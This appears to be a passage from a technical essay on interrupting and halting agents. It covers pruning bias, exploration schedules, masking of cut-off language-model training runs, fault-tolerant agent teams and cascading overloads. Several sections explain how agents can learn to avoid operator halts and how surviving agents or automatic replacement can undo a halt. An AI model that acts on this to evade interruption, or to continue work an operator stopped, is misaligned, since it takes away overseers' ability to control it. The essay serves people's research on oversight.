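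Pruning also removes more data from some states than from others. In a state where the operator always tries to interrupt, a step survives only if every agent ignores the operator. If ten agents each independently ignore 7% of interruptions, that happens in fewer than one step in 100 billion. Pruning therefore leaves almost no training data from the situations that worried the operator.

### When operators interrupt because something is going wrong

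Lemma 1 relies on an independence assumption, which El Mhamdi and colleagues state as Lemma 2. Given the state and the joint action, whether an interruption occurred must be independent of the reward and the next state. An operator who interrupts an agent because a bad outcome is about to occur breaks this assumption.

For example, suppose instance 5 decides how many code changes to release at once, and instance 3 carries out the release. The reward for a small release is always 0.5. The reward for a large one is 1 if it works and −20 if it takes the website down, which would happen one time in ten without an operator. The average reward for a large release is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so instance 5 should choose small ones.

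Now an operator watches the error logs and halts instance 3 whenever an outage is about to begin. If each release counts as one step, pruning removes every halted release from both instances' data. The large releases that remain were all successful, so the accident rate appears to be zero instead of 10% and a large release appears to be worth 1. Instance 5 therefore learns to prefer large releases, although the operator never halted it.

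| Share of outages the operator prevents | Outage rate in the pruned data | Apparent value of a large release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −1.1 |
| 50% | 5.3% | −0.1 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

Instance 5 switches to large releases once the operator prevents more than about 78% of the outages, so a more careful operator produces more misleading data.

Keeping the halted releases in the data isn't enough to solve this. If a halted release earns 0, large releases average 0.9, which is still more than 0.5. The 0.9 is accurate only while the operator prevents the outages. Learning the true value would require assigning instance 5 the −20 that the operator averted, and someone would have to judge whether the outage was coming. Another option is to divide the release into shorter steps and include the error logs in the observed state. The halt would then depend on the observed state,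 and the independence assumption could hold again. Pruning would leave little data about releases with errors in the logs, but it would no longer make those releases look safe.

A similar bias arises if the operator sees an agent's chosen action before deciding whether to override it. In the theory, the operator decides whether to interrupt before the agent chooses. If the operator of the matching game instead lets b choose and then blocks 95% of its 0s, b plays 0 in only 31% of the steps without an interruption, so agent a learns to play 1 even with the interrupted steps removed.

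Orseau and Armstrong had already warned in a footnote that removing interrupted histories could introduce a bias. They pointed to a short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, in which an agent chooses between two actions. Leaving aside the discount factor, action b is worth 1/2. Action a is worth 1/3 because it sometimes leads to a poor state, where the agent is always interrupted. If the agent deletes every episode that contains an interruption, action a appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent switches to it and is interrupted more often. El Mhamdi and colleagues delete single steps, whereas this example deletes whole episodes. Developers training language models also usually drop whole runs rather than single steps.

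*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures a related effect in real data. Driving world models predict video of what happens next on the road. Their usual training recordings contain almost no collisions, partly because collisions are rare and partly because the drivers and safety operators making the recordings prevent them. The researchers gave two existing models 100 real scenes from half a second before a crash, and the models predicted a collision in 9% and 12% of them. A new model also trained on accident videos predicted a collision in 86%, but it gave false alarms in 8% of harmless clips from the same source, compared with 2% for the older models. The new model also had a different training objective, so the missing collisions may not explain the whole gap.

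The difference also affected decisions. The researchers used the predictions to choose between braking and driving on as a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a van. The new model's predictions led to braking at every decision point, while those of one of the older models led to braking at only 30% of them.

### Endless exploration and agents that never return

Theorem 4 also needs agents that never stop exploring. In Theorem 1, El Mhamdi and colleagues give two schedules for the exploration rate ε and the probability θ of obeying an interruption. The first depends on n, the number of visits to the current state so far:

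ε = c / n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′ / n^(1/m)

Here c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The second schedule is the logarithmic one from the single-agent case, with log t in place of n^(1/m).

The number of agents matters because the proof relies on steps in which all m agents explore at once and none is interrupted. The probability of such a step is proportional to εᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ. For the agents to keep trying every combination of actions, these probabilities must add up to infinity over all visits.

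The first schedule, as published, doesn't achieve this. With an m-th root, εᵐ and (1 − θ)ᵐ are each proportional to 1/n, so their product is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. The proof works with a 2m-th root, which makes the product proportional to 1/n. For a single agent, this gives the square-root schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient.

The corrected schedule reduces exploration and ignored interruptions extremely slowly in large groups. With both constants set to 1, a single agent explores 0.1% of the time after a million visits to a state and ignores 0.1% of interruptions. After the same number of visits, both rates are still about 50% for each agent in a group of ten and about 93% in a group of 100. Reaching 1% takes 10,000 visits for a single agent and 10⁴⁰ for a group of ten.

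Under the logarithmic schedule, the rates don't depend on the number of agents, but joint exploration becomes very rare. After a million steps, ten agents would all explore without interruption in fewer than one step in 10²². Both calculations are for the worst case, in which the operator always tries to interrupt every agent.

*How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (2017), a press release from the researchers' university, EPFL, suggests training agents in a simulation first and then deploying them with a low exploration rate. An agent that ignores an operator in a simulation does no harm, though the agents would still have to encounter the relevant situations there.

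None of these schedules helps with an agent that never resumes. If the operator terminates agent b and the theory treats this as an endless interruption, Θ is 1 at every later step. Pruning then discards all new data, and the remaining agents permanently stop learning. A long pause stops their learning until it ends.

The alternative is to remove b from the model and treat the remaining agents as a smaller group playing a new game. They can learn again, but they start with values from the old game, and the theory doesn't cover how well they will cope while they relearn. Orseau and Armstrong left open a related case, in which an agent knows that an interruption is coming, for instance at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should then prepare its tasks so that the interruption does little damage, and they thought this might require "a completely different solution".

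### Cut-off runs in language-model training

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often have to handle unfinished runs. A run, or rollout, is one attempt at a task. Some runs reach a limit on length or time, and the training system stops others to save computing time or update the weights. Developers can penalize an unfinished run, resume it later, or mask it so that it doesn't affect the weights, which is essentially pruning applied to a whole run.

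The choice also affects what the model learns from other runs. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose eight copies of a model each make one attempt at a task. Four attempts are right and get a reward of 1, two are wrong and get −1, and two are cut off. If the cut-off attempts also get −1, the right attempts have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If the developers remove the cut-off attempts before calculating the average, the advantages become about 0.7 and −1.4. Stopping two copies has changed what the other six contribute to the shared weights, even though those six ran exactly as before.

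*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and its university partners, tested both penalizing and masking cut-off answers. The default penalty could punish sound reasoning just for being long. Masking these answers, a method called overlong filtering, raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36. The researchers later added a penalty that begins at 16,384 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and grows until the limit of 20,480, and the score rose from 38 to 41. The techniques were added one after another, so these gains may depend on the order.

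Masking hasn't helped consistently since then. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that it helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where penalties for cut-off answers added a lot of noise, but that training without it worked better at 32,000. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), penalizing cut-off answers made the model use tokens more efficiently and kept it able to improve in later stages. In the same report, the selection problem reappeared with one form of masking, as accuracy kept rising among the answers that finished while overall training accuracy fell.

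Masking also tends to make answers longer. *VL Norm* (2025) found the longest answers with overlong filtering, probably because it removes the penalty for running over the length limit. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), masking more of the cut-off answers made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Performance peaked earlier but at a lower level. Without a penalty for running over, models may also be cut off more often.

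The opposite happened during one training run in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software. The share of attempts that exhausted their budget fell from 39.5% to 6.6%, and the agents took fewer turns to finish. They may have learned to avoid the cut-off or become better at the task, but the figures don't show which.

Discarding runs can also seriously harm training if most of the discarded runs are failures. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) tested a variant that learned only from successful runs. Its average accuracy was 9.8, compared with 36.2 for the full method, and the model stopped using its tools. No operator halted runs in this test, but discarding halted runs would skew the data in the same way if the operator mainly halted runs that were going badly.

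Many newer systems resume interrupted runs instead. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) can stop a run after any token and saves its internal state so that it continues "as if never stopped". In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), an interruption neither triggers a final reward nor releases the unfinished part of the run for training. This avoids penalizing the run unfairly or losing it. However, the model's weights may change before a run resumes, so different versions of the model produce different parts of the same run. *Laminar* (2025) found that this can slow learning. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) corrects for the parts that older weights produced.

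Some systems treat a run differently depending on why it stopped. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, masks runs that ended because of an execution failure but keeps valid runs that the agent didn't finish. ESPO deliberately stops runs that seem likely to fail and scores them as failures, much like penalizing instance 5 for the outage that the operator prevented. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, reports that ESPO has a 2.7% rate of stopping runs that would have succeeded. It scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.4% when the same share of runs was stopped at random. *ARC* (2026) stops groups of attempts that look unhelpful but can restart them, which cut generation time by 37.4% and recovered 98.9% of the groups worth keeping.

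These studies all measure accuracy, answer length, stability or cost. Nobody appears to have tested whether masking, penalizing or resuming runs changes how a model later responds to an operator who stops it, or what other agents learn from the halt. A length limit is also a poor substitute for an operator, because it applies equally to every run and the agent can avoid it by finishing sooner. Resuming seems the least likely of the three to teach avoidance, because a run that resumes without a trace of the interruption gives the model nothing to associate with being stopped. This is an inference from how the training works, and it applies only when the run continues after the halt.

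## What trained teams do when members disappear

A team has to continue without a terminated agent, whereas an interrupted one may come back. The theory of interruption barely covers how well a trained team copes with this loss. Research on fault tolerance is more useful, because losing a broken agent affects a team in much the same way as losing a halted one. These studies usually measure how much of the task a team completes after losing members. A high score can mean that the remaining agents kept doing their own work well, or that they finished the lost agents' work, which an operator may not have wanted.

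### Why a fixed team can fail

Suppose five agents always train together, and each agent's network receives the relative positions of its four teammates as eight numbers. When a teammate disappears, the software still has to fill that teammate's two slots. Zeros would mean that the teammate is in the same place as the agent. Any other filler value may also look like a real position, or be unlike anything the network has received before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, de Souza and Endler, 2026) points out that a fixed filler value doesn't explicitly mark the slot as empty.

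The five agents may also have divided the work in a way that needs all of them. If one agent always covered the north of the map, the other four had no reason to learn to go there. In *PublicAgent* (2025), a language-model team answers questions about public data, and the effect of removing an agent depended on its role. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyzes it, the system produced no meaningful output in 243 to 280 cases. It still gave an answer without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, but with less detail or weaker logic.

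### Credit for an agent that has left

If agents can leave during training, the learning algorithm also has to assign them credit for reward the team earns later. Suppose agent b can open a gate by burning out its own motor. Five steps later, its teammates walk through the gate and the team earns a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the gate is worth about 5.9 to the team. But if b's record ends when its motor fails, the action appears to be worth nothing, so b learns to leave the gate closed.

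Cohen and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 with MA-POCA, an algorithm for teams whose members can join or leave partway through an episode. According to Lamenza and colleagues, its posthumous credit assignment credits an agent's earlier decisions for rewards the team receives after the agent has gone. Older methods often kept a departed agent in the data as an "absorbing state", a placeholder that stays the same until the episode ends. MA-POCA instead includes only the agents still active, using attention, a network component that can combine information from any number of agents.

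Lamenza and colleagues made the opposite choice about credit in their own algorithm, F-MADDPG. During training, it moves its value estimates toward this target for each drone:

target = r + γ·(1 − d)·Q(next state)

Here r is the team's reward, γ is the discount factor, and d is 1 if the mission has ended or this drone has just failed. The survivors' targets include the future value of the smaller team, while the failed drone's target includes only its last reward. Lamenza and colleagues saw no sign that the lack of posthumous credit caused problems. This is plausible for their task because the team earns its reward as soon as a drone reaches a sensor. The failures were also random, so they didn't make any particular action look worse than the others.

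An operator's halts are not random. If they tend to follow certain actions, an agent that loses all later reward when halted will learn to avoid those actions, and so avoid being halted, much as Orseau and Armstrong's robot learned to stay indoors. Posthumous credit should weaken this effect, because a halted agent would then lose only as much reward as the team loses without it, which would be almost nothing if the others could finish everything. Neither algorithm seems to have been tested with an operator.

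### Drones that trained in teams of different sizes

The drones in Lamenza and colleagues' simulation collect data from up to 36 ground sensors by flying within 20 meters of them. All drones use the same policy. Its input is the relative positions of the 12 nearest uncollected sensors and the seven nearest working drones, with a mask that marks which slots are in use. When a drone fails, it drops out of the others' input. The team receives a reward of 10 for each sensor it collects data from, and a small penalty for every step without a collection.

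Training missions began with one to eight drones. Every active drone adds its own experience to the training data, so large teams would have dominated the data if all sizes had been equally common. Lamenza and colleagues therefore chose each team size N with a probability proportional to 1/N. Compared with equal probabilities, this raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points, and by 9.7 points for a drone flying alone. Results for small teams matter here because a large team becomes a small one as it loses drones.

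To test mid-mission losses, the researchers made each drone fail permanently with probability p after every step, but always left at least one working. They trained three policies with different values of p and tested each under all three values. The policy trained without failures completed 99.6% of missions when no drones failed and 99.7% at the highest failure rate (p = 0.002). Its average time was 31.2 seconds in both cases.

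Training with more failures didn't consistently help. The policy trained with p = 0.0005 completed about 99% of missions in 36 to 37 seconds, while the one trained with p = 0.002 completed 99.6% in about 33 seconds. Each policy came from a single training run, so these differences may be due to chance.

Even the "frequent" failures may have been fairly rare. If a step lasted one second, a drone would have had only a 6% chance of failing during a 31-second mission. A second, much harsher test started with five drones and raised p as high as 1, where four of the five vanish after the first step. A policy trained only in teams of five succeeded much less often as p rose. The policy trained on different team sizes kept a high success rate throughout, probably because it had already flown many missions alone.

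Training on different team sizes may matter more than the mask. A simpler network that received −1 for every empty slot also reached a success rate near 100% after such training, although its missions took 7.2 seconds longer on average. The comparison varied the number of drones at the start of a mission, not the number lost during it.

No sensor in this task is assigned to a particular drone. When a drone is lost, the sensors it would have visited stay in the other drones' input and the team still earns 10 for each, so the survivors take over its work by doing what they always do.

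### Training against chosen malfunctions

Random failures rarely happen at the worst moments. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTA, a training method that looks for those moments. It adds two learners to a team of agents, the Switcher and the Adversary. At each step, the Switcher chooses one agent to malfunction, or none. If it chooses one, the Adversary picks that agent's action, either at random or to do as much damage as possible, while the other agents follow their own policies.

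The team maximizes its total discounted reward. The Switcher receives −r at each step, where r is the team's reward, and incurs a penalty c whenever it causes a malfunction. Suppose c is 1. If taking over a car in the middle of an intersection lowers the team's reward by 5, the Switcher gains 4 by doing it. If taking over a car on an empty road lowers the team's reward by 0.2, the Switcher would lose 0.8, so it does nothing. A higher c limits training to the most damaging malfunctions. With c near 0, the Switcher can intervene everywhere, which tends to make the team too cautious. Another version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of malfunctions.

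Mguni and colleagues prove that this game has a unique minimax value, which the team can guarantee itself whatever the Switcher does and which the Switcher can prevent it from exceeding. They show that the update rule is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two sets of value estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeated updates lead to the same solution from any starting point. The convergence result covers values stored in a table or calculated as a weighted sum of fixed features, but not the deep networks used in the experiments.

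The experiments compared standard algorithms with and without MARTA while agents malfunctioned. Added to QMIX, a common algorithm for cooperative teams, it increased the final return, the total reward per episode, by the following amounts:

| Benchmark | Task | Gain in return |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | cross intersections without colliding | 11.1% |
| SimpleTag | several pursuers catch a fleeing agent | 21.4% |
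| Level-Based Foraging | collect food that may need several agents at once | 44.6% |
| SMACv2, 3m | win a StarCraft battle with three units | 114.9% |
| SMACv2, 8m | win a StarCraft battle with eight units | 9.3% |

With VDN, another base algorithm, the gains averaged 37.8% in Traffic Junction and 116.7% on the three-unit StarCraft map over three training runs. The large difference between the two StarCraft maps fits Mguni and colleagues' explanation that one failure does more harm in a small team because it has less redundancy. A Switcher that learned when to trigger malfunctions also produced much better policies than one that triggered them at random.

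The malfunctioning agents in MARTA stay in the environment and act badly, so the results apply more to interrupted agents than to terminated ones. In the interruption scheme's terms, the Switcher decides when to interrupt and the Adversary provides the interruption policy. MARTA's goal is the reverse of safe interruptibility, though, because it trains a team to maximize its reward while the interruptions continue.

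### Carrying on and taking over

Suppose each agent in the fleet of ten coding agents has ten tasks of its own, and the operator stops instances 3 and 7 before they begin. If the other eight finish only their own tasks, the fleet completes 80 of 100. If the fleet completes all 100, the other eight have also done the stopped agents' 20. But a total of 80 is ambiguous, because the eight might have finished those 20 and neglected 20 of their own. Distinguishing these outcomes requires separate scores for the share of their own tasks that the running agents complete and the share of the stopped agents' unfinished tasks that they complete.

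Most of these studies report one score for the whole team, and what that score measures depends on the task. In Traffic Junction, every car has its own route, so a team is robust if the other cars avoid the faulty one and carry on. In Level-Based Foraging, the others can still collect food that one agent leaves behind, so a higher return may partly reflect agents taking over its work. MARTA's results don't separate this takeover from agents carrying on with their own work.

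*DRAMA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system explicitly designed for agents to take over tasks from those that fail. Its language-model agents do household tasks in a simulated home. A scheduler scores every pair of agent and task by how free the agent is and how close it is to the task's likely location. It then gives each agent up to two tasks to maximize the total score. For every task, it also ranks the other agents as backups. The first backup monitors the working agent's regular status signal and takes over the task if the signal stops. If the first backup also fails, the next one takes over.

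A team that shrank from five agents to four and then three needed 52.8 steps on average to finish, compared with 46.7 for a constant team of five and 60.0 for a constant team of three. The remaining agents took over because the scheduler's rules made them, not because they had learned to in training. The language model only worked out how to carry out the task.

In a separate test of whether teams could finish after losing members, DRAMA succeeded and all five competing systems failed because they couldn't reassign the lost agents' tasks. For the speed comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every system the final goal and the current progress. The four competing language-model systems then finished in 55.0 to 57.6 steps after the same losses, only slightly slower than DRAMA. Surviving agents seem to need few special mechanisms to take over, as long as they can see what remains to be done.

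It is also unclear how much the backups help a team finish faster after losing a member. Removing the backup system raised the average from 57.2 steps to 60.9 when a team fell from four agents to three, but it also added about three steps for a team that stayed at four throughout.

### Removing agents from language-model teams

Language-model agents usually haven't been trained together, so whether a team survives a loss depends mainly on which agents pass information to which others, and on whether the software replaces missing agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes three basic structures: a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next; a hierarchy, in which some agents direct others; and a flat team, in which every agent can talk to every other. The paper studied agents that make mistakes rather than agents that disappear.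 No one appears to have removed agents from all three structures in a single experiment, though two studies from 2026 come close.

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed members from teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents before the task began. The agents worked independently, in a fully connected group, under an orchestrator that handed out subtasks, or in a mixture where workers under an orchestrator could also talk to one another. The researchers measured how evenly the effect of removal was spread across agents, on a scale from 0 (only one agent matters) to 1 (all matter equally). On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, independent agents scored 0.72 and the fully connected group 0.71, while the group with an orchestrator scored 0.58 and the mixture 0.60. Teams that depended on an orchestrator achieved little or nothing without it.

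Other agents were dispensable. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing to the full team. Removing the agent the method ranked first for removal raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder research benchmark, even the first removal lowered performance.

Lu and colleagues also asked language models to predict how a team would perform without a given agent. On individual PlanCraft tasks, 30% to 52% of the predictions were wrong, mostly because the models expected success where the reduced team failed. An operator who asks a model how a halt will affect the rest of the fleet may therefore get an overly optimistic answer.

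In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left every agent running but lost, delayed or corrupted messages between them in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from one stage, when results are handed to the agent that checks them or makes the final decision. When that message never arrived, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other teams, because the evidence could still reach the last agent by another path. At the two earlier stages, success rates differed by less than 0.7 points.

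A halted agent also stops sending messages, so these results probably apply partly to halts. But Zhou and colleagues never took away an agent's ability to work, and a second path for a message doesn't help if no agent produces its content. Having several agents do the same work helps with this problem. In *ORCH* (2026), three models analyze the same question and another step merges their answers. Dropping one model lowered accuracy on the MMLU-Pro test from 73.3% to 70.0%. Neither remaining model had to take over its work, because both were already analyzing the whole question.

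Terminating agents at random during a task is much more damaging when each has a separate role. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, did this to several frameworks for language-model teams, all running GPT-4.1 mini. Their accuracy at writing programs with graphical interfaces changed as follows:

| Framework | No terminations | Random terminations |
|---|---|---|
| C+I | 68.1% | 4.5% |
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% |
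| RTADev | 66.3% | 21.9% |
| AgentVerse | 66.5% | 32.9% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% |

AgentVerse and EvoMAC, which organize their own teams, lost less performance when members disappeared than MetaGPT and RTADev, which have fixed roles. C+I adds agents that challenge and inspect the other agents' messages, which helped when outputs were corrupted but not when the agents producing them were gone.

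MA-Mesh, the researchers' own framework, attaches a monitoring program to each agent. If an agent doesn't respond in time, or if other agents repeatedly reject its work, a "meta-agent" that takes no part in the task starts a new agent in the same role. The surviving agents keep their own roles. The team recovers almost fully, but it does so by effectively reversing the termination.

In *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agents themselves carry out a kind of partial halt. They review one another's work, and if an agent's results stay poor, they route its tasks to others with the same ability. The isolated agent still relays messages and receives occasional test tasks, and it gradually returns to normal work when its results improve. This is sensible for an agent with a temporary fault, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that an operator had stopped for misusing its access,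 since such an agent might pass every test of competence.

### When fault tolerance works against a halt

A team's ability to cope with losses is useful when the operator stops an agent to update a machine. It also makes halts less disruptive, so an operator may be more willing to stop an agent on mere suspicion. It becomes a problem when the operator stops an agent because its task should not continue, since the remaining agents may carry on with that task.

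A halt can fail to stop a team's work even if no agent notices the operator or objects. With no failures, the drone policy took an average of 46 seconds to finish a mission with five drones and 119 seconds with one, so an operator who stopped four of the five to prevent the data collection would mostly delay it. In DRAMA, a halted agent stops sending its status signal, just as a broken one does, and its backup takes over. In MA-Mesh, a halted agent fails to respond in time and the meta-agent replaces it.

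MARTA's Switcher learns which agent to disable, and when, to harm the team's performance most, while the team learns to limit that harm. Someone trying to stop the team's task by halting a single agent would look for the same agent and moment. This kind of training is a concern because it should weaken the partial halts that would otherwise work best. That is an inference from how the game works, as the experiments did not test whether anyone could still stop the task.

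Developers usually count it as a success when agents take over a missing agent's task. In test scenarios from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the expected response to an agent crash is to reassign its task. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) includes detecting unresponsive agents and giving their tasks to others as a design goal. Both are reasonable for crashes, since a crash doesn't indicate whether anyone still wants the work done.

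The benchmarks all simulate failures rather than an operator's decisions. Agents vanish at random, at set points in the task, or when an adversary chooses, and the goal stays the same afterwards. No team loses points for finishing work that someone meant to stop, so the scores can't show whether a team would leave such work alone if told to. A fairer test would remove the same agents in two conditions. Completing the task would earn reward in the first, where the task remains open, and count as a failure in the second, where the operator has canceled it.

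The drone study suggests that the second condition might require little. Its mask already removes collected sensors from the drones' input. If the operator also masked the forbidden sensors before stopping a drone, the remaining drones would have no reason to fly to them and could go on collecting the rest.

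## Extra load on the instances still running

When the remaining agents take over a halted agent's work, the extra load may make them slower, less thorough or unavailable, even though their weights and instructions haven't changed. Companies that run large websites know this problem well because their servers also share work and sometimes stop, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software rather than AI agents.

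### How much more each instance has to do

If n equal instances share a fixed amount of work and the operator stops k of them, the load on each remaining instance is multiplied by n/(n − k). Stopping one of ten instances increases the load by 11%, stopping two increases it by 25%, and stopping five doubles it.

Response times grow much faster than that. Suppose ten instances answer requests from other programs. Each can serve 100 requests a minute, and together they receive 800, so each gets 80. In the simplest standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random, each takes a random time to serve, and the instance serves one at a time. The mean response time, including the wait, is

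1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the rate at which the instance can serve requests and λ is the rate at which they arrive. Before the halt, this is 1/(100 − 80) = 1/20 of a minute, or 3 seconds. Only 0.6 seconds of that is actual service, and the rest is waiting. Because μ − λ is the instance's spare capacity, halving the spare capacity doubles the response time.

| Instances stopped | Requests per minute for each survivor | Spare capacity per minute | Mean response time |
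|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 3 seconds |
| 1 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 5.4 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | grows without limit |

With two instances stopped, requests arrive on average exactly as fast as the remaining instances can serve them. They still fall behind, because an instance is sometimes briefly idle and can never make up the lost time.

The table assumes that each instance has its own queue. If all of them draw from a single queue, no instance sits idle while requests wait for another one. The same model then gives a mean response time of about 0.7 seconds before the halt and 1.0 seconds after one instance is halted. A shared queue doesn't add capacity, though, so eight instances still can't keep up with 800 requests a minute.

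Whether the remaining instances can keep up also depends on how the work is passed on. Under DRAMA's rules, one designated backup would inherit all 80 requests a minute from a stopped instance. It would then face 160 a minute and fall behind after a single halt, while the load on the other eight would not change.

Coding agents that take a new task only after finishing the last one are less likely to be overloaded when others are halted. With eight agents instead of ten, a fixed list of tasks takes 25% longer, but no agent has to work on more than one task at a time. The agents can still overload whatever they share, such as a test server, a token quota or the people who approve their changes.

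### How an overload spreads

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes failures that grow because each one makes the next more likely. In the ten-instance example, stopping three instances could start one:

1. The other seven receive 114 requests a minute each and can serve 100, so each queue grows by about 14 a minute.
2. The programs that send the requests wait at most 30 seconds for an answer. After three and a half minutes, each queue holds 50 requests, or 30 seconds of work, and new requests start to time out.
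3. The senders try again. The instances can't tell that anyone has given up on the original requests, so they work on both copies. If the senders submit everything twice, each instance receives 229 requests a minute.
4. One instance runs out of memory and crashes. Its share goes to the other six, which now receive 267 a minute each.
5. These fail sooner than the first one did, and the load on the rest rises again.

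Retries can make a small overload grow. In one of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 a second. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later on top of the next 10,100, so 200 fail in that second and 300 in the one after. Retries at several levels also multiply. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one click by a user can cause 64 attempts on the database at the bottom. Agent systems can multiply retries in the same way when the program that runs the agent retries a failed model call, the agent repeats the tool call, and an orchestrator hands the whole task to another agent.

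Automatic replacement can add to the load. A system like MA-Mesh, which replaces agents that don't respond in time, would also replace agents that are merely overloaded. That would throw away their context and add the work of rebuilding it. Google recommends separate checks for whether a process is running and whether it can take a given request. It also suggests that, during a cascading failure, operators temporarily switch off the checks that kill slow servers.

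### Overload that outlasts the halt

Restarting the three stopped instances won't end the overload if the senders are still submitting every request twice, because 1,600 requests a minute will reach a fleet that can serve 1,000. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for metastable failures, which are overloads that sustain themselves after their trigger has gone. The trigger can be a burst of requests or a loss of capacity. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) gives the failure of some machines as an example of lost capacity. A partial halt also removes capacity, so it could trigger a metastable failure too.

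Whether a system can get stuck this way depends on how much the overload can amplify itself. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove that a system always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below

normal capacity / maximum amplification.

If senders retry each request at most twice, the load can triple, so a fleet that can handle 1,000 requests a minute is safe only up to 333. At 800 requests a minute, it is vulnerable. If retries can add no more than 10% to the load, the threshold rises to 909, and the fleet running at 800 recovers once the stopped instances return. With no limit on retries, no load is safe. These thresholds would be lower if the overload also slowed the instances down.

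The length of the halt also matters, because amplification takes time to build up. The fleet has 1,000/800 = 1.25 times the capacity it normally needs, so a halt that ends before retries have raised the load by 25% leaves no lasting overload.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how common these failures are. They identified 21 metastable failures, though some were only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. Adding one from inside Twitter gave them 22 cases from 11 organizations. The publicly reported failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of them, and in more than half, engineers had to reduce the load to recover.

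Those counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for this kind of incident and companies publish mainly their worst ones. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade, which is a better indication of how common they are. They are probably a small share of all failures but a considerable share of the serious ones.

One of the 22 cases closely resembles a planned partial halt. Engineers were restarting a database's servers in turn for maintenance. Each restart shifted load to the other servers, which then also had to help the restarted server catch up on what it had missed. The overload sustained itself until the engineers turned off a feature so that the servers could rejoin.

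AWS had another such failure in October 2025, described in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Just before midnight on October 19, a software fault made a central database unreachable. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needed this database to renew its temporary registration of each server, so the registrations began to expire. Engineers restored access to the database at 2:25 a.m., but so many servers now needed registering that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It ended only after engineers limited incoming work and, from 4:14 a.m., restarted parts of the management system. All servers were registered again by 5:28, about three hours after database access was restored.

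Later that morning, automatic health checks at AWS had an effect similar to a partial halt. They took healthy equipment out of service because its network settings hadn't arrived yet, which left some applications with too little capacity for their traffic. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. AWS then planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a program that distributes requests among servers, can remove in this way.

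### Keeping the survivors out of overload

The simplest protection is spare capacity. Google gives the example of a service that needs four clusters of servers at its peak and runs six, so that it can lose two. In the ten-instance fleet, an operator who wants to stop two instances and keep the 3-second response time would need to start with twelve. Google also advises testing a system until it breaks and then checking whether it recovers, because it is very hard to predict which resource will run out first. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable.

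If the load still exceeds capacity, an instance should reject requests early rather than accept work it can't finish in time. Senders should wait longer after each failed attempt and randomize the wait so that they don't all retry at once. In Google's *Handling Overload*, a request gets at most three attempts, and a sender may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With the three-attempt limit alone, traffic can almost triple, but adding the 10% limit keeps it to about 1.1 times its original level. Only the layer directly above the overloaded one should retry, which prevents the 64-fold increase.

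Rejecting requests still takes work, so Google also limits requests at the sender. Once a sender has attempted twice as many requests in two minutes as the server accepted, it starts dropping some before they reach the network. Google also labels each request with one of four levels of importance, and overloaded servers reject the least important ones first. An agent fleet could similarly postpone code cleanup to keep capacity for an urgent security fix.

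Once a cascade has begun, a small reduction in traffic may not help. Google describes a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began crashing at 11,000. Going back to 9,000 wouldn't stop the crashes if only a tenth of the servers were still healthy, because they could handle only about 1,000. Google recommends fixing the trigger, cutting traffic drastically, letting most servers recover and then raising the load gradually.

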